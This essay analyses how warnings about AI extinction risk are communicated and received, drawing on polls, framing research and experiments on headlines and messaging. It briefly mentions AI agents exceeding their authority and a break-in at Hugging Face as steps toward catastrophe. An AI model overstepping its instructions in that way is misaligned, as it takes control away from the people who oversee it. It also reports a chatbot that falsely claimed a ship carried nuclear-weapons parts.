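Chief executives of AI companies have the hardest time with frame consistency, because they warn about the dangers of AI while building ever more powerful versions of it. The economics blogger Noah Smith collects their estimates in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI once put the risk of human extinction at about 2%, and later called it "big enough to take seriously." Dario Amodei of Anthropic has repeatedly given a 25% chance that AI dooms humanity or that things go very badly, though he once said 10%. Blaze Media's column *AI's PR is in the toilet* compares the situation to Russian roulette in which "the people loading the cylinder are asking to be trusted."

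Elon Musk's record is even easier to attack. He signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for an immediate moratorium on more powerful AI, and less than four months later announced his own AI company, xAI.

Coxon's thread included an explanation for this behavior, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish. He wrote that many people at OpenAI haven't really taken in the risks, and that people at Anthropic have but are racing to get there first because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. Smith gives much the same explanation and adds a motive he considers less important, the hope that superintelligence will make people more or less immortal. Somebody who expects to die within a few decades might accept a 25% chance of dying sooner in exchange for a 25% chance of living forever, but other people might reasonably object to being exposed to that risk.

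A company could warn about AI and build it without contradicting itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 25% if a careful company stays out of the race, because reckless ones will carry on, and 20% if it joins and leads. Joining then lowers the risk by five percentage points, and the company's conduct fits its warning. But if joining makes everyone hurry and raises the chance to 30%, the company has made catastrophe more likely despite its good intentions.

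Outsiders can't tell which set of numbers is right, and a company that cared only about money would give the same explanation. The explanation therefore resolves the contradiction but gives people little reason to trust the speaker.

Conduct that requires sacrifice would be more persuasive. Anthropic says it is taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension," according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. The public can test that promise when a competitor is about to release something better and Anthropic has to decide whether to wait. Calling for everyone to slow down, as major AI companies did in September 2026, requires much less sacrifice, but it is still what we would expect from people in the trap Stanciuc describes, where stopping alone gives the lead to whoever worries least.

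Smith also mentions that Anthropic has spent money lobbying for more government control of AI. Critics often say that established companies want regulation because it protects their position, but Smith thinks the companies' fears are sincere. A good test of sincerity would be whether a company still supports a law that costs it more than it costs its competitors.

### The charge that extinction is a sales pitch

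Some critics think executives talk about extinction because it helps them sell AI. Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, a communication professor at Boston College, gives the most careful version. Laid out as premises, with the conclusion that others often draw from them, the charge goes like this:

1. AI companies have spent enormous sums on a speculative business, so they need investors and customers to believe that the technology is extraordinarily powerful.
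2. A technology that could kill everyone would be extraordinarily powerful.
3. People who hear the warning therefore think more highly of the product, which helps the companies.
4. So the warning gives nobody a reason to believe in extinction.

Serazio argues for the first three but doesn't draw the conclusion. He writes that the risks can be real and that the warnings can be "*both* alarmist and advertising."

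The claim about money is hard to dispute, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock market listings that could value them at around a trillion dollars. The claim about power is also true, but something can be powerful without being useful. Serazio jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilization could surely handle some work emails, but a nerve agent is also powerful and has no use in an office.

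The weakest premise is that the warnings help the companies. Smith thinks they are a terrible way to sell anything. He imagines a salesman offering a microwave that cooks perfectly, permanently paralyzes the whole family and has a 2 to 25% chance of destroying the human race. Public opinion seems to support him. The Blaze column cites an NBC News survey in which 26% of registered voters felt positive about AI and 46% felt negative, and Serazio himself calls the technology "deeply unpopular." Investors may react differently, since they might accept a small chance of doom for a large chance of enormous profits. Neither writer offers evidence of how the warnings affect a company's share price or sales.

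Even if the warnings did help, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because a company can profit from a true claim. The same applies to Philip Ball's complaint that the industry wrote the doom story. But we do learn less from an executive's warning if we suspect it is advertising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an executive who believes in the danger would warn about it 80% of the time, and that one who doesn't would do so 60% of the time because it is good for business. A listener who starts 50% sure that the executive is sincere should be only about 57% sure after hearing the warning. Now suppose that 2% of researchers who believe in the danger would give up their shares over it, compared with 0.2% of those who don't believe in it. A listener who starts at 50% should end up about 91% sure that a researcher who does this is sincere.

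People who make the extinction claim have two good replies to the charge that it is a sales pitch. One is that we usually believe people who speak against their own interest, as Coxon did when he gave up his shares and Hubinger did when he admitted that his company had no plan. The other is that many of those who warn have no AI to sell, including Hinton, Bengio, Yudkowsky and Soares. Nonprofits do need donations and authors want to sell books, but anyone who writes about AI for a living has an incentive of about that size, including the people who make the charge.

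Both replies refute the more common charge, that the speakers don't mean what they say, but they don't quite answer Serazio, who counts Coxon's post as part of the sales pitch "intentional or not." If a warning can work as advertising without the speaker knowing it, the speaker's sincerity doesn't disprove Serazio's charge.

### What mentioning present harms does to the speaker

A speaker who mentions present harms is much harder to accuse of advertising, because no company would promote a chatbot by telling customers about teenagers who took their own lives after using it. A warning that covers both present harms and extinction could therefore make the speaker seem more sincere, even if the present harms are not evidence of extinction risk. It could also show that the speaker cares about people who have already been hurt, which would help a profession that only 15% of Americans think shares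 their values.

The audience might also suspect that the speaker is exploiting a dead child to promote a theory about superintelligence. That would be a reasonable suspicion about a group that had ignored the subject of chatbots and children for years until it became popular, but much less reasonable about somebody who had been working with the families all along.

A safety researcher also risks speaking outside the field in which people consider them an expert. Someone who understands how engineers train a model may know nothing about adolescent psychology or electricity prices. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggests this is a real concern. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 20th out of 24 risks for severity, which experts rated only for risks they had expertise in. It ranked 8th when all the experts could choose the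 three risks that worried them most. One explanation the survey offers is that experts outside a field respond to the most prominent risks, much as other people do.

On the other hand, the same survey shows that experts commonly mix the two kinds of risk, so someone who says they worry about both may be sincere. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, at 26.8%, but disinformation (22.1%) was slightly ahead of dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

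The choice of harm could also alienate one side of the political audience. Walter and colleagues found that liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did in 2025, compared with a gap of 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023. AI researchers can therefore still be heard by both sides. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* reports that warnings on controversial subjects affect how people see a scientist's politics and credibility. Harm to children is probably a safer subject than data centers' carbon emissions.

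Smith advises the companies to talk about terrorism because people already believe in it, whereas everyone has seen *The Terminator* and nobody thinks it is real. This advice would also suit safety researchers, since terrorists using AI to design a virus are much closer to their field than electric bills are.

An experiment could show which of these reactions people actually have. Everyone would read the same extinction warning from the same safety researcher, and half would also read her account of chatbots that harm children. They would then say whether she knows what she's talking about and, as a separate question, whether she means it. The three reactions predict different answers:

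| How listeners react to the added harm | Perceived knowledge | Perceived sincerity | A further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cares about the victims | Stays the same | Rises | The rise is larger if she has helped families before |
| She is exploiting the victims | Stays the same | Falls | The fall disappears if she has a long record on the issue |
| She is outside her field | Falls | Stays the same | The fall disappears if a child psychologist describes the harm |

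Some listeners might admire the researcher's concern while others resent it, and the average would then show no change. Telling a random half of the readers about her record would help reveal this split. The experimenters should also measure belief in the extinction claim separately, since people could easily come to like her more without believing her more.

Campaigners can use several speakers so that nobody has to talk about a subject they don't know. At the Pro-Human Assembly, bereaved parents talked about chatbots and Senator Sanders talked about banning superintelligence, but the audience had to work out for itself how the two subjects were connected.

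### How much the messenger matters

The best experiment on who delivers messages about AI found that the messenger made hardly any difference. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four read a short text about AI and energy, which was either positive (AI could cut the energy that buildings use) or negative (AI could use as much electricity as a whole country). Each version cited either scientists or the news media as its source. The fifth group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

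The content of the message affected the rating far more than its source did. Compared with the group that read nothing, positive texts raised the rating by about 21 points and negative texts lowered it by about 29. The negative text lowered it by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from the news. For the positive texts, the effect differed by a quarter of a point between the two sources. Among more than a dozen outcomes, the source made a reliable difference to only one, people's preference for a refrigerator with AI in it. With that many outcomes, one such result could easily be chance. Brodeur and colleagues also cite an earlier study of home heating that compared four kinds of messenger and found no effect.

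This result counts against the expectation that an admiral or a Nobel laureate will transform a message, but the experiment was a weak test of sincerity. The texts differed by only a few words, the journalists were passing on scientists' findings, and nobody in the story had given up anything or had anything to sell. Readers also got specific figures for electricity use, which they could partly judge for themselves. They can't do that with a claim about superintelligence, so they may rely more on the speaker. Nobody seems to have tested whether people believe the extinction claim more when the person making it has resigned over it.

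The negative texts about electricity also lowered people's expectations of what AI will do to humanity, by 10.5 points on the same 200-point scale. This has some bearing on carry-over, because a familiar complaint can evidently worsen someone's general view of AI. But thinking that AI will be bad for humanity is a much weaker belief than thinking that it will kill everyone.

The public has a less favorable view of AI than the people who build it. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public had a favorable view of AI's long-term impact. An earlier Pew survey found more optimism in both groups and a wider gap, with 56% of experts and 17% of the public favorable. A frightened insider therefore goes against the usual opinion of the profession, which ought to make the warning more informative than the same warning from a random member of the public.

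The companies' warnings don't seem to have earned them much trust. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults ended on September 20, 2026, twelve days after Coxon's post. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight, and 55% thought slowing down would be good. Yet 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

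The poll also provides only rough evidence of how Coxon's post affected opinion. The share of people who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39%. If the August sample was about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points, so opinion may not have changed. Even if it did, the companies called for a slowdown during the same few weeks, and the poll can't separate the effect of Coxon's resignation from that of his former employers agreeing with part of what he said.

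## How an extinction claim can become one grievance among many

People can trust a speaker and still mistake her warning for a different one. In March 2026, protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office for a rally called Stop the AI Race, carrying signs such as "IT'S SMART ENOUGH." Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes AI-generated coverage that instead showed a woman screaming into a megaphone in front of a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner. Image generators tend to produce typical scenes, so the mistake is a small hint that people expect a protest against AI to be about jobs.

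The grievance reading predicts that human audiences make the same mistake. Written out as premises and a conclusion, it goes like this:

1. People file everything bad about AI under one heading.
2. When they hear several complaints together, they judge each one by what they can see of it.
3. Extinction has the least to show.
4. So they take the extinction claim for an exaggeration, or pay no attention to it.

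### Where the argument is weak

Some people seem to lump all their complaints about AI together. In April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about the risk of extinction from AI. PauseAI, whose chat server he had reportedly posted on, condemned the attack. But Transformer found strangers on Instagram cheering, including one who asked where to contribute to a bail fund. The technology journalist Brian Merchant thought the story appealed to people because it singled out billionaire executives who answer to nobody. If fear of extinction was the motive, much of the audience apparently missed it and applauded an attack on a rich man. We can't tell how common this reaction was from a few comments that a journalist picked out.

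But people can group two claims together without believing them equally. Most people would list yellow teeth, stale curtains and lung cancer among the harms of smoking, and the minor harms don't make them doubt that smoking causes cancer. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First made a similar point to Transformer about people who worry mainly about jobs and surveillance. "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet," he said, referring to the AI in the *Terminator* films.

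The smoking example also counts against the idea that people judge complaints by what they can see. Nobody has watched a cigarette cause a tumor, but people believe it happens because doctors explained it for decades. Extinction gets no such explanation when it appears as half a sentence at the end of a list, although it needs more argument than the other claims. This lack of space seems to me a bigger problem for combined warnings than the fact that people can't see the harm.

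Campaigners have no example of human extinction to show, as with any disaster that people have so far avoided. But they can show events that would come earlier on the same path, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. The evidence they can show for an extinction claim therefore depends partly on which other grievances they list with it.

The conclusion also treats two reactions as one, though a researcher could separate them. People who ignored the extinction claim won't mention it when asked afterwards what the message was about, and their beliefs about it won't have changed. People who thought it was exaggerated will remember it and rate it as unlikely. They may also trust the speaker less about deepfakes, which could hurt everyone whose grievance is on the list.

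### More problems, more groups

Campaigners still have a good reason to list more grievances. In *Mesomobilization Contexts*, Gerhards and Rucht (1991) studied two protests in West Berlin, one against a visit by Ronald Reagan in 1987 and one against a congress of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in 1988. For each protest, they diagrammed how the claims depended on one another in the two-page leaflet that all the supporting groups had signed.

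The Reagan leaflet was mostly about peace. The IMF leaflet covered debt and hunger in poor countries, the destruction of rain forests, arms exports, refugees, the burdens on women, and unemployment in Germany, and blamed them all on one unjust world economic order. This comparison is the basis for the earlier hypothesis that a frame covering more problems reaches more groups if the problems are plausibly connected. Gerhards and Rucht warn that a long list without that connection overextends the frame. They also suggest that fitting a problem into a larger framework makes the problem more plausible, which is close to carry-over.

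The evidence is thin. About 80,000 people marched against the IMF and 50,000 against Reagan, which fits the hypothesis. But the IMF campaign had two years of preparation and 475 meetings and other events, compared with 81 for the Reagan campaign. It also had slightly fewer supporting groups, 133 against 140, although a broader frame should reach more groups. Gerhards and Rucht reply that the IMF organizers started from a harder position, since Berliners had protested against Reagan before and the IMF was a fairly new issue. That may be right, but it's easy to explain any result when there are only two campaigns and both succeeded.

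Their account of how the groups linked their concerns is more useful. Each group wrote its own leaflet, with a sentence or two linking its usual concern to the shared one. The unions argued that indebted countries buy fewer imports, which costs jobs in Germany. Women's groups argued that IMF austerity drove women into prostitution and that men from rich countries were the customers, and they took action against travel agencies that sold flights to Thailand. Neighborhood groups complained that the police would close streets and interrupt the subway to protect the bankers.

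People inside the groups connected the problems, and they had months to do it. Someone reading an AI petition on a phone has perhaps a minute and must connect deepfakes to extinction themselves, unless the campaigner does it for them.

The Berlin organizers also had an audience that already shared a theory. Gerhards and Rucht think both leaflets could appeal only to the left, because they drew on classic leftist ideas about capitalism and power. Campaigners against AI extinction want support from conservatives as well, and they can't assume that everyone who sees their petition already has a theory of why technology companies cause harm.

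Broad frames have succeeded elsewhere. According to a study that Benford and Snow review, the Chilean left of the 1950s and 1960s talked only about the working class and left no room for feminism, while the "return to democracy" frame of the 1980s accommodated women's groups. But Benford and Snow also report that movements that extend their frames to win new supporters tend to end up arguing about purity and turf. In the American labor movement of the late nineteenth century, members extended the frame in ways the leaders disliked, and the movement became less stable. An AI safety group that invites artists, parents and the neighbors of data centers should expect them to have their own ideas about what the campaign is for.

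### Testing two lists

Suppose one campaigner lists deepfakes, water use and extinction, and another lists AI agents exceeding their authority, weak oversight and extinction. Each list has three items, all involving AI.

A listener can plausibly connect data centers' water use, deepfakes and extinction risk as complaints about the industry behind them all, but the claims don't support one another. Solving one problem wouldn't be a reason to worry less about the others. If every data center switched to recycled water tomorrow, nobody would have a reason to think extinction less likely, and the number of deepfakes wouldn't change.

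The other list passes the test fairly well. If agents became far more capable over ten years without once exceeding their instructions, the extinction claim should lose much of its force. It would also lose some if governments had inspectors who could halt a dangerous training run and had shown they would do so. The items are steps in one account of how things might go wrong, in which a system does something nobody asked for, no one can stop it, and a later, much more capable system does the same.

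Under Gerhards and Rucht's hypothesis, the second list should reach far fewer groups than a list with deepfakes and water on it, which is a serious drawback. When agents break into a company, the people most directly affected are the company's engineers, who don't have a union march or a parents' association. The campaigner therefore has to trade off reach against a better connection.

The IMF organizers avoided much of this trade-off by describing every problem as the result of one abstract cause. An AI campaign could try "companies are building things that nobody can make them stop building." Water use fits that description if the campaigner talks about who made the decision rather than how many gallons are used. The forum essay *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* reports that residents of Doña Ana County, New Mexico, found their mailboxes full of flyers promising investment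 and careers in return for approving a $165 billion data center. Its author, a technology founder new to AI safety, thinks that data center protesters object partly to planning decisions that enrich other people at their expense. A campaign that described the data center this way could present it as an example of weak oversight.

But Ketelaars found that protesters repeat everyday claims more often than abstract ones. This points in the opposite direction from Gerhards and Rucht, though both findings may be correct. Organizers of existing groups can work with an abstract cause, and each group can then give its members something concrete. A campaign without such groups has to address individuals directly, and they may remember the complaint about water but forget the broader cause.

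### AI as part of a larger complaint

Trippenbach and colleagues think the public places AI in an even broader category. In their five-country survey, only 31% of people were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Optimists were more often men and better off, while women and people on lower incomes worried more. Other research finds that richer people trust institutions more and that poorer people more often feel aggrieved. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude from these patterns that people see AI as part of "the system" and like or dislike it depending on how well the system serves them. On this account, most people regard AI as one of several forces that make life more pressured and less stable, rather than as a problem in itself.

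The extinction claim would become one complaint about AI within a much larger complaint about modern life, which Trippenbach and colleagues see as an opportunity. AI ranks low among the problems people consider important, so a campaign about AI alone starts with little interest. If people already connect AI with insecure work and unaccountable companies, a campaigner can draw on their interest in those subjects. In the same survey, 42% thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, against 33% who thought they did. Trippenbach and colleagues expect worries about jobs and children to create demand for policies that would also reduce the larger risks.

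Their explanation is plausible, but they haven't tested it. Poorer people may distrust AI because it threatens their particular jobs, whatever they think of institutions. A good test would compare people with the same income and the same kind of work who differ in how much they trust institutions. If those with less trust worry more about AI, that would support the explanation. Researchers could then test whether these people respond differently to a warning about AI alone than to one that presents AI as one more thing powerful people have imposed on them.

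Even if the explanation is right, the opportunity is mainly to raise salience, and people angry at the system could direct that anger at an unhelpful target. Benford and Snow describe Dutch farmers who blamed the European Union for their troubles but were angry at their own government. Voters who blame AI companies for their insecurity might likewise turn their anger on whichever party is in office.

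### What would satisfy each audience

Combined campaigns may face their worst problems when they succeed. The forum essay lists many recent victories on present harms. Britain extended its Online Safety Act to chatbots after the Grok scandal and required platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours. Character.AI, the largest companion chatbot company, barred under-18s from open-ended chat after families sued over teenagers' deaths. California passed a law on companion chatbots.

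A parent who joined a campaign because of chatbots could reasonably leave it after seeing the last two. If the campaign also made the extinction claim, it has lost a supporter, and the legislature thinks it has already granted everything the campaign could ask for. The table gives my judgment of how far some remedies would go.

| Remedy | Present harm it addresses | Effect on the danger in the extinction claim |
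|---|---|---|
| Taking down intimate images within 48 hours | Sexual deepfakes | None |
| Keeping under-18s out of open-ended chat | Chatbots that harm children | None |
| Blocking a local data center | Noise, water use and electric bills | Small, since the company may build elsewhere |
| Compulsory incident reports and independent audits | Several, depending on what companies must report | Some, if the rules cover agents that exceed their authority |
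| An international ban on superintelligence | Almost none | Large, if governments can enforce it |

Trippenbach and colleagues report a pattern in internet searches that fits this worry. Hardly anyone searched for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when searches rose after the press covered suicides connected with chatbots. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout. News of a present harm apparently led people to look up regulation but not extinction. Searches are a crude measure, though, because someone newly frightened of superintelligence might well use a different search term.

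The essay's reply is that narrow laws grow. Molly Russell was a British teenager whose death a coroner attributed partly to "the negative effects of online content." Her father's campaign began with harmful posts on Instagram and contributed to a law on platform accountability, age checks and oversight, which ministers have kept extending. In California, a privacy campaign and the Cambridge Analytica scandal led to a law that about twenty states have copied. The hope is that rules for chatbots will create incident reporting, testing and independent inspectors, and that governments can later apply these to the most powerful models.

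The author calls this the least proven part of the argument, and the examples support that. The Online Safety Act grew to cover more harms of the same general kind, those that people see or suffer online. Controlling what a company may train is a much larger step. California did pass its first law on developers of frontier AI, the most powerful models, in the same 2025 session as its chatbot law. But legislators had passed a stronger frontier safety bill the year before, which the governor vetoed, so they were already working on catastrophic risk before the chatbot law passed.

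Gerhards and Rucht noticed that the Berlin protesters mostly demanded the opposite of what they complained about and said little about how to achieve it. Everyone in a coalition can support a similarly vague demand, such as "proper oversight of AI", but a government can meet it with a takedown rule. A campaign that combines present harms with extinction could protect itself by writing down beforehand which law would count as success on each, so that a win on deepfakes isn't mistaken for a win on extinction too.

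### Three ways to campaign

The essay favors leading with present harms when talking to the public, for reasons that have more to do with power than belief. Lobbyists do best when a policy is technical and hardly anyone is watching, while politicians pay attention to voters when an issue might decide an election. The essay cites a study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions, which found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect, and argues that this is how politics works when the public isn't paying attention. Britain's child safety laws survived strong opposition because voters of all parties cared about them. Extinction has so far inspired no comparable pressure, and it comes last in tests of which messages make people want to act.

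This position partly avoids the grievance reading because it doesn't depend on anyone believing in extinction. "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones," the author writes. The author treats carry-over only as a wager that a parent who learns why nobody can make a chatbot reliably safe for children may go on to think about what that means for stronger systems. Transformer reports that some safety campaigners have feared the opposite, that present harms would push extinction out of legislation altogether, and the author gives no example of a law in which this didn't happen.

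ControlAI, by contrast, states the extinction claim plainly. With three full-time staff, by the essay's count, it persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back its position publicly. It proposes a ban on superintelligence. Even listeners who reject this message can't easily mistake it for a complaint about electric bills, and politicians who support it know what law to ask for.

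The number of parliamentarians is impressive for such a small team, and it shows that extinction can be a respectable subject for elected politicians. It is weaker evidence about everyone else, because a legislator in a meeting can ask questions for half an hour, while someone reading a petition may see only half a sentence on the subject. Backbenchers also risk little by publicly backing a campaign, and Britain still has no law on superintelligence. Nobody has sent a second team into the same offices to open with deepfakes, so we can't say whether the plain approach did better than a combined one would have.

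The two approaches can coexist. Benford and Snow mention that the American movement against the death penalty split into abolitionists and lawyers who tried to save their clients one at a time. The two groups disagreed about remedies and methods but recognized that they needed each other. A similar split over AI would have some people working on chatbots and others on superintelligence, with each group honest about which problem it was working on.

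Some writers on the left consider the extinction debate a distraction. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic calls the debate largely beside the point, though he allows that rogue agents and superintelligence may deserve worry. His best example, from CNN, is an American military analyst who used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot falsely reported that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons program, and planes had taken off before officials realized the mistake and called off a planned boarding of the ship. He also describes personnel who reportedly relied on an AI tool to catch errors before a strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls.

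The items on Marcetic's list are more closely connected than those in most combined warnings, because each results from people trusting a flawed technology too much. The list includes a route to global catastrophe, since a fight between the United States and China could turn nuclear. But he thinks AI is dangerous because it makes mistakes, while the extinction claim is about AI that is extremely good at getting what it pursues. A campaigner who uses both will have to explain how one technology can be both too stupid and too clever. One answer, which needs more explanation than a line on a leaflet allows, is that a system can be very good at hacking but very bad at knowing when to stop.

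Safety campaigners ought to take seriously the suggestion in Jacobin that overstating what AI can do has encouraged armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready. If so, talk of superintelligence might also make people trust today's chatbots more than they should. That is a reason to describe current systems accurately, but it doesn't make the future danger any less likely. Experiments can measure whether talk of extinction also draws attention away from present harms.

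### Three hundred marchers and eight hundred groups

According to the forum essay, turnout confirms that extinction is the wrong message for the public. About 300 people joined the London march in February 2026, and between a few dozen and a couple of hundred joined the San Francisco protest the next month. Meanwhile, more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were organizing against data centers. A petition in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a project. Opponents stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026.

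The difference in political strength is real, but the comparison is unfair in some ways. Signing a petition takes a minute and going to a march takes most of a day, so 1,800 signatures and 300 marchers are not directly comparable. A total for 49 states will also be larger than a count on one street in London, and a delayed data center may still open a year later.

Belief is harder still to read from these figures. The number of people at a protest is the number of believers multiplied by the share of believers who turn up. London has roughly nine million residents. If 10% of them believed the extinction claim and one believer in 3,000 marched, 300 people would attend. If only 1% believed it and one in 300 marched, the crowd would be exactly the same size. (These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that every marcher came because of extinction, which we know is false.)

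The share of worried people who protest depends on whether protesting seems likely to work. Opponents of a data center have a specific site to protest at, a planning meeting to attend and a few local officials who face reelection. Without similar targets, a Londoner who is terrified of superintelligence may doubt that a march will influence a company in California. Koopmans and Duyvendak used political opportunity to explain the protests after Chernobyl, and here it favors the data center's opponents.

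The data center protesters don't provide evidence of belief in the other direction either. The essay's author says none of them are protesting AI in the abstract, and a person can object to a humming building next door while using a chatbot every day. Linking local fights to a larger cause won't necessarily make them grow into one, and some movements stay local even when they talk about global issues. *Scope Mismatch* (2021) compared campaigns against American military sites and found that similar attempts to join local complaints to wider issues led to movements of very different sizes.

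Gerhards and Rucht recorded an even starker contrast between Berlin, where 80,000 people marched against the IMF and the World Bank, and Washington, where the same institutions met a year later. In Washington, about fifty people attended an alternative meeting in a church, and a few militants held a blockade that, by agreement with the police, lasted no more than four minutes. Delegates from about forty of Berlin's protest groups had been meeting regularly for years, so they already knew whom to contact when the IMF and the World Bank came. It's unlikely that Berliners simply found the case against the IMF that much more convincing than people in Washington did.

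## What experiments and polls show about belief, concern and action

Researchers can learn what people believe by asking them, but not from crowd sizes. The studies so far mostly measure concern or willingness to act, and hardly any test whether telling people about a present harm increases their belief in AI extinction claims.

### Headlines about doom and headlines about bias

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a complaint that critics of the extinction claim often make, that talk of doom distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February, used 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, 4,800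 Americans.

Each experiment had four groups. Participants in three of them read five headlines, with their opening lines, on one topic: existential risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Existential risk here means AI escaping human control with potentially catastrophic results. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across topics.

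People then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

The existential headlines made AI look more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the rise was 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, or 6 to 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in June, it was 0.31 points, only about 3% of the range, and that result became statistically weak once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. They had registered 69 in advance, and if all were false, three or four would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

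The table lists the effects of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms, where distraction should have appeared as a fall.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
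| Impact if they happen | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just short |
| Impact if they happen | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |

Only one result suggests that headlines about doom distract people from immediate harms. Concern about those harms fell by 0.42 in May, but the fall disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test in June. In the other results, concern stayed the same or rose slightly.

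The February result is the most relevant to the dispute over carry-over, because headlines about extinction raised ratings of present harms by 0.18, almost two-thirds as much as they raised ratings of extinction. The most likely explanation is that bad news about AI makes people gloomier about AI in general, which also fits the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues in which texts about electricity use lowered people's hopes for humanity. But the effect was smaller in June, and campaigners need the reverse effect, in which news about present harms raises concern about extinction.

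The capability question also has a problem, which Hoes and Gilardi noticed after the first experiment. Respondents were asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" something, but a person can think AI is capable of killing everyone and still be confident that it never will. The increases the article reports for existential risk are all in capability, so they are weaker evidence about belief in the extinction claim than the article's title might suggest.

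A factor analysis also counts against the grievance reading. It separated people's ratings of existential risks from their ratings of immediate harms, and the ratings within each set tended to rise and fall together. If people lumped everything bad about AI together, as the grievance reading supposes, a single factor should have covered both sets. This isn't decisive, because two factors can still be related, and people who rate statements one at a time have more reason to separate them than people who skim a petition.

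Respondents rated existential risks well below immediate harms for both capability and likelihood, but about the same for impact. The similar impact ratings seem strange, since a catastrophe for humanity would be far worse than a biased hiring tool. The scale is probably part of the reason. It stops at ten, so someone who gives misinformation an eight can rate human extinction only two points higher.

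People have read the study in different ways. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems." The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, treating the distraction claim as refuted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, is more careful. It accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether extinction risk draws funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from present harms. The review is right to separate the two questions, because a survey respondent can worry about both kinds of risk at once, while a minister with time for one AI bill has to choose. If worries about AI were complements in the economist's sense, each would also raise the other,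 but most of the numbers in the table are too small or unreliable to show that.

### The comparison that would test carry-over

The same experiments directly test carry-over, which is whether reading about immediate harms such as bias or misinformation makes an AI catastrophe seem more likely. The people who read about immediate harms also rated existential risks, so their ratings can be compared with the control group's.

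The article is about distraction, though, and its text gives coefficients only for the existential headlines. This leaves the most relevant comparison in the literature unsettled. Hoes and Gilardi deposited their data and code at Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so anyone could quickly work out the answer for all three experiments.

The data should be good enough to detect a moderate effect. In June, a change of 0.12 on the five-point scale had a P-value of 0.02, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.05. Carry-over of 0.15 points, slightly more than half the effect of the existential headlines themselves, would therefore probably show up, but carry-over of 0.05 could easily go unnoticed.

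A rise might come from the same general gloom as before, without readers seeing any connection between biased software and human extinction. That would still be carry-over, but a campaigner shouldn't expect it to last once an opponent argues against it. If there were no rise, that would show only that headlines of this sort had no such effect on people who read them two years before the break-in at Hugging Face.

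Hoes and Gilardi also had no group that read both sets of headlines, so their data cannot show whether an extinction warning is more convincing when it appears with a present harm. Most campaigns now try to combine the warning and the harm in this way.

### Picking the best and the worst of four messages

Campaigners who prefer to lead with jobs and children often cite a message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, who surveyed 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025. The test used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and the least compelling. They did this 15 times, so each person saw each message about three times on average.

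Pollsters call the method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. People who rate messages one by one tend to give them all high marks, so pollsters have them choose the best and worst instead, which produces a ranking. A message scores around zero if people pick it as best and worst equally often, and below zero if they mostly pick it as worst.

The jobs theme scored highest. The children theme also did very well, with similar scores for all three of its messages. Weapons of mass destruction had a modest score. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest score of all. The paper's abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics," but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

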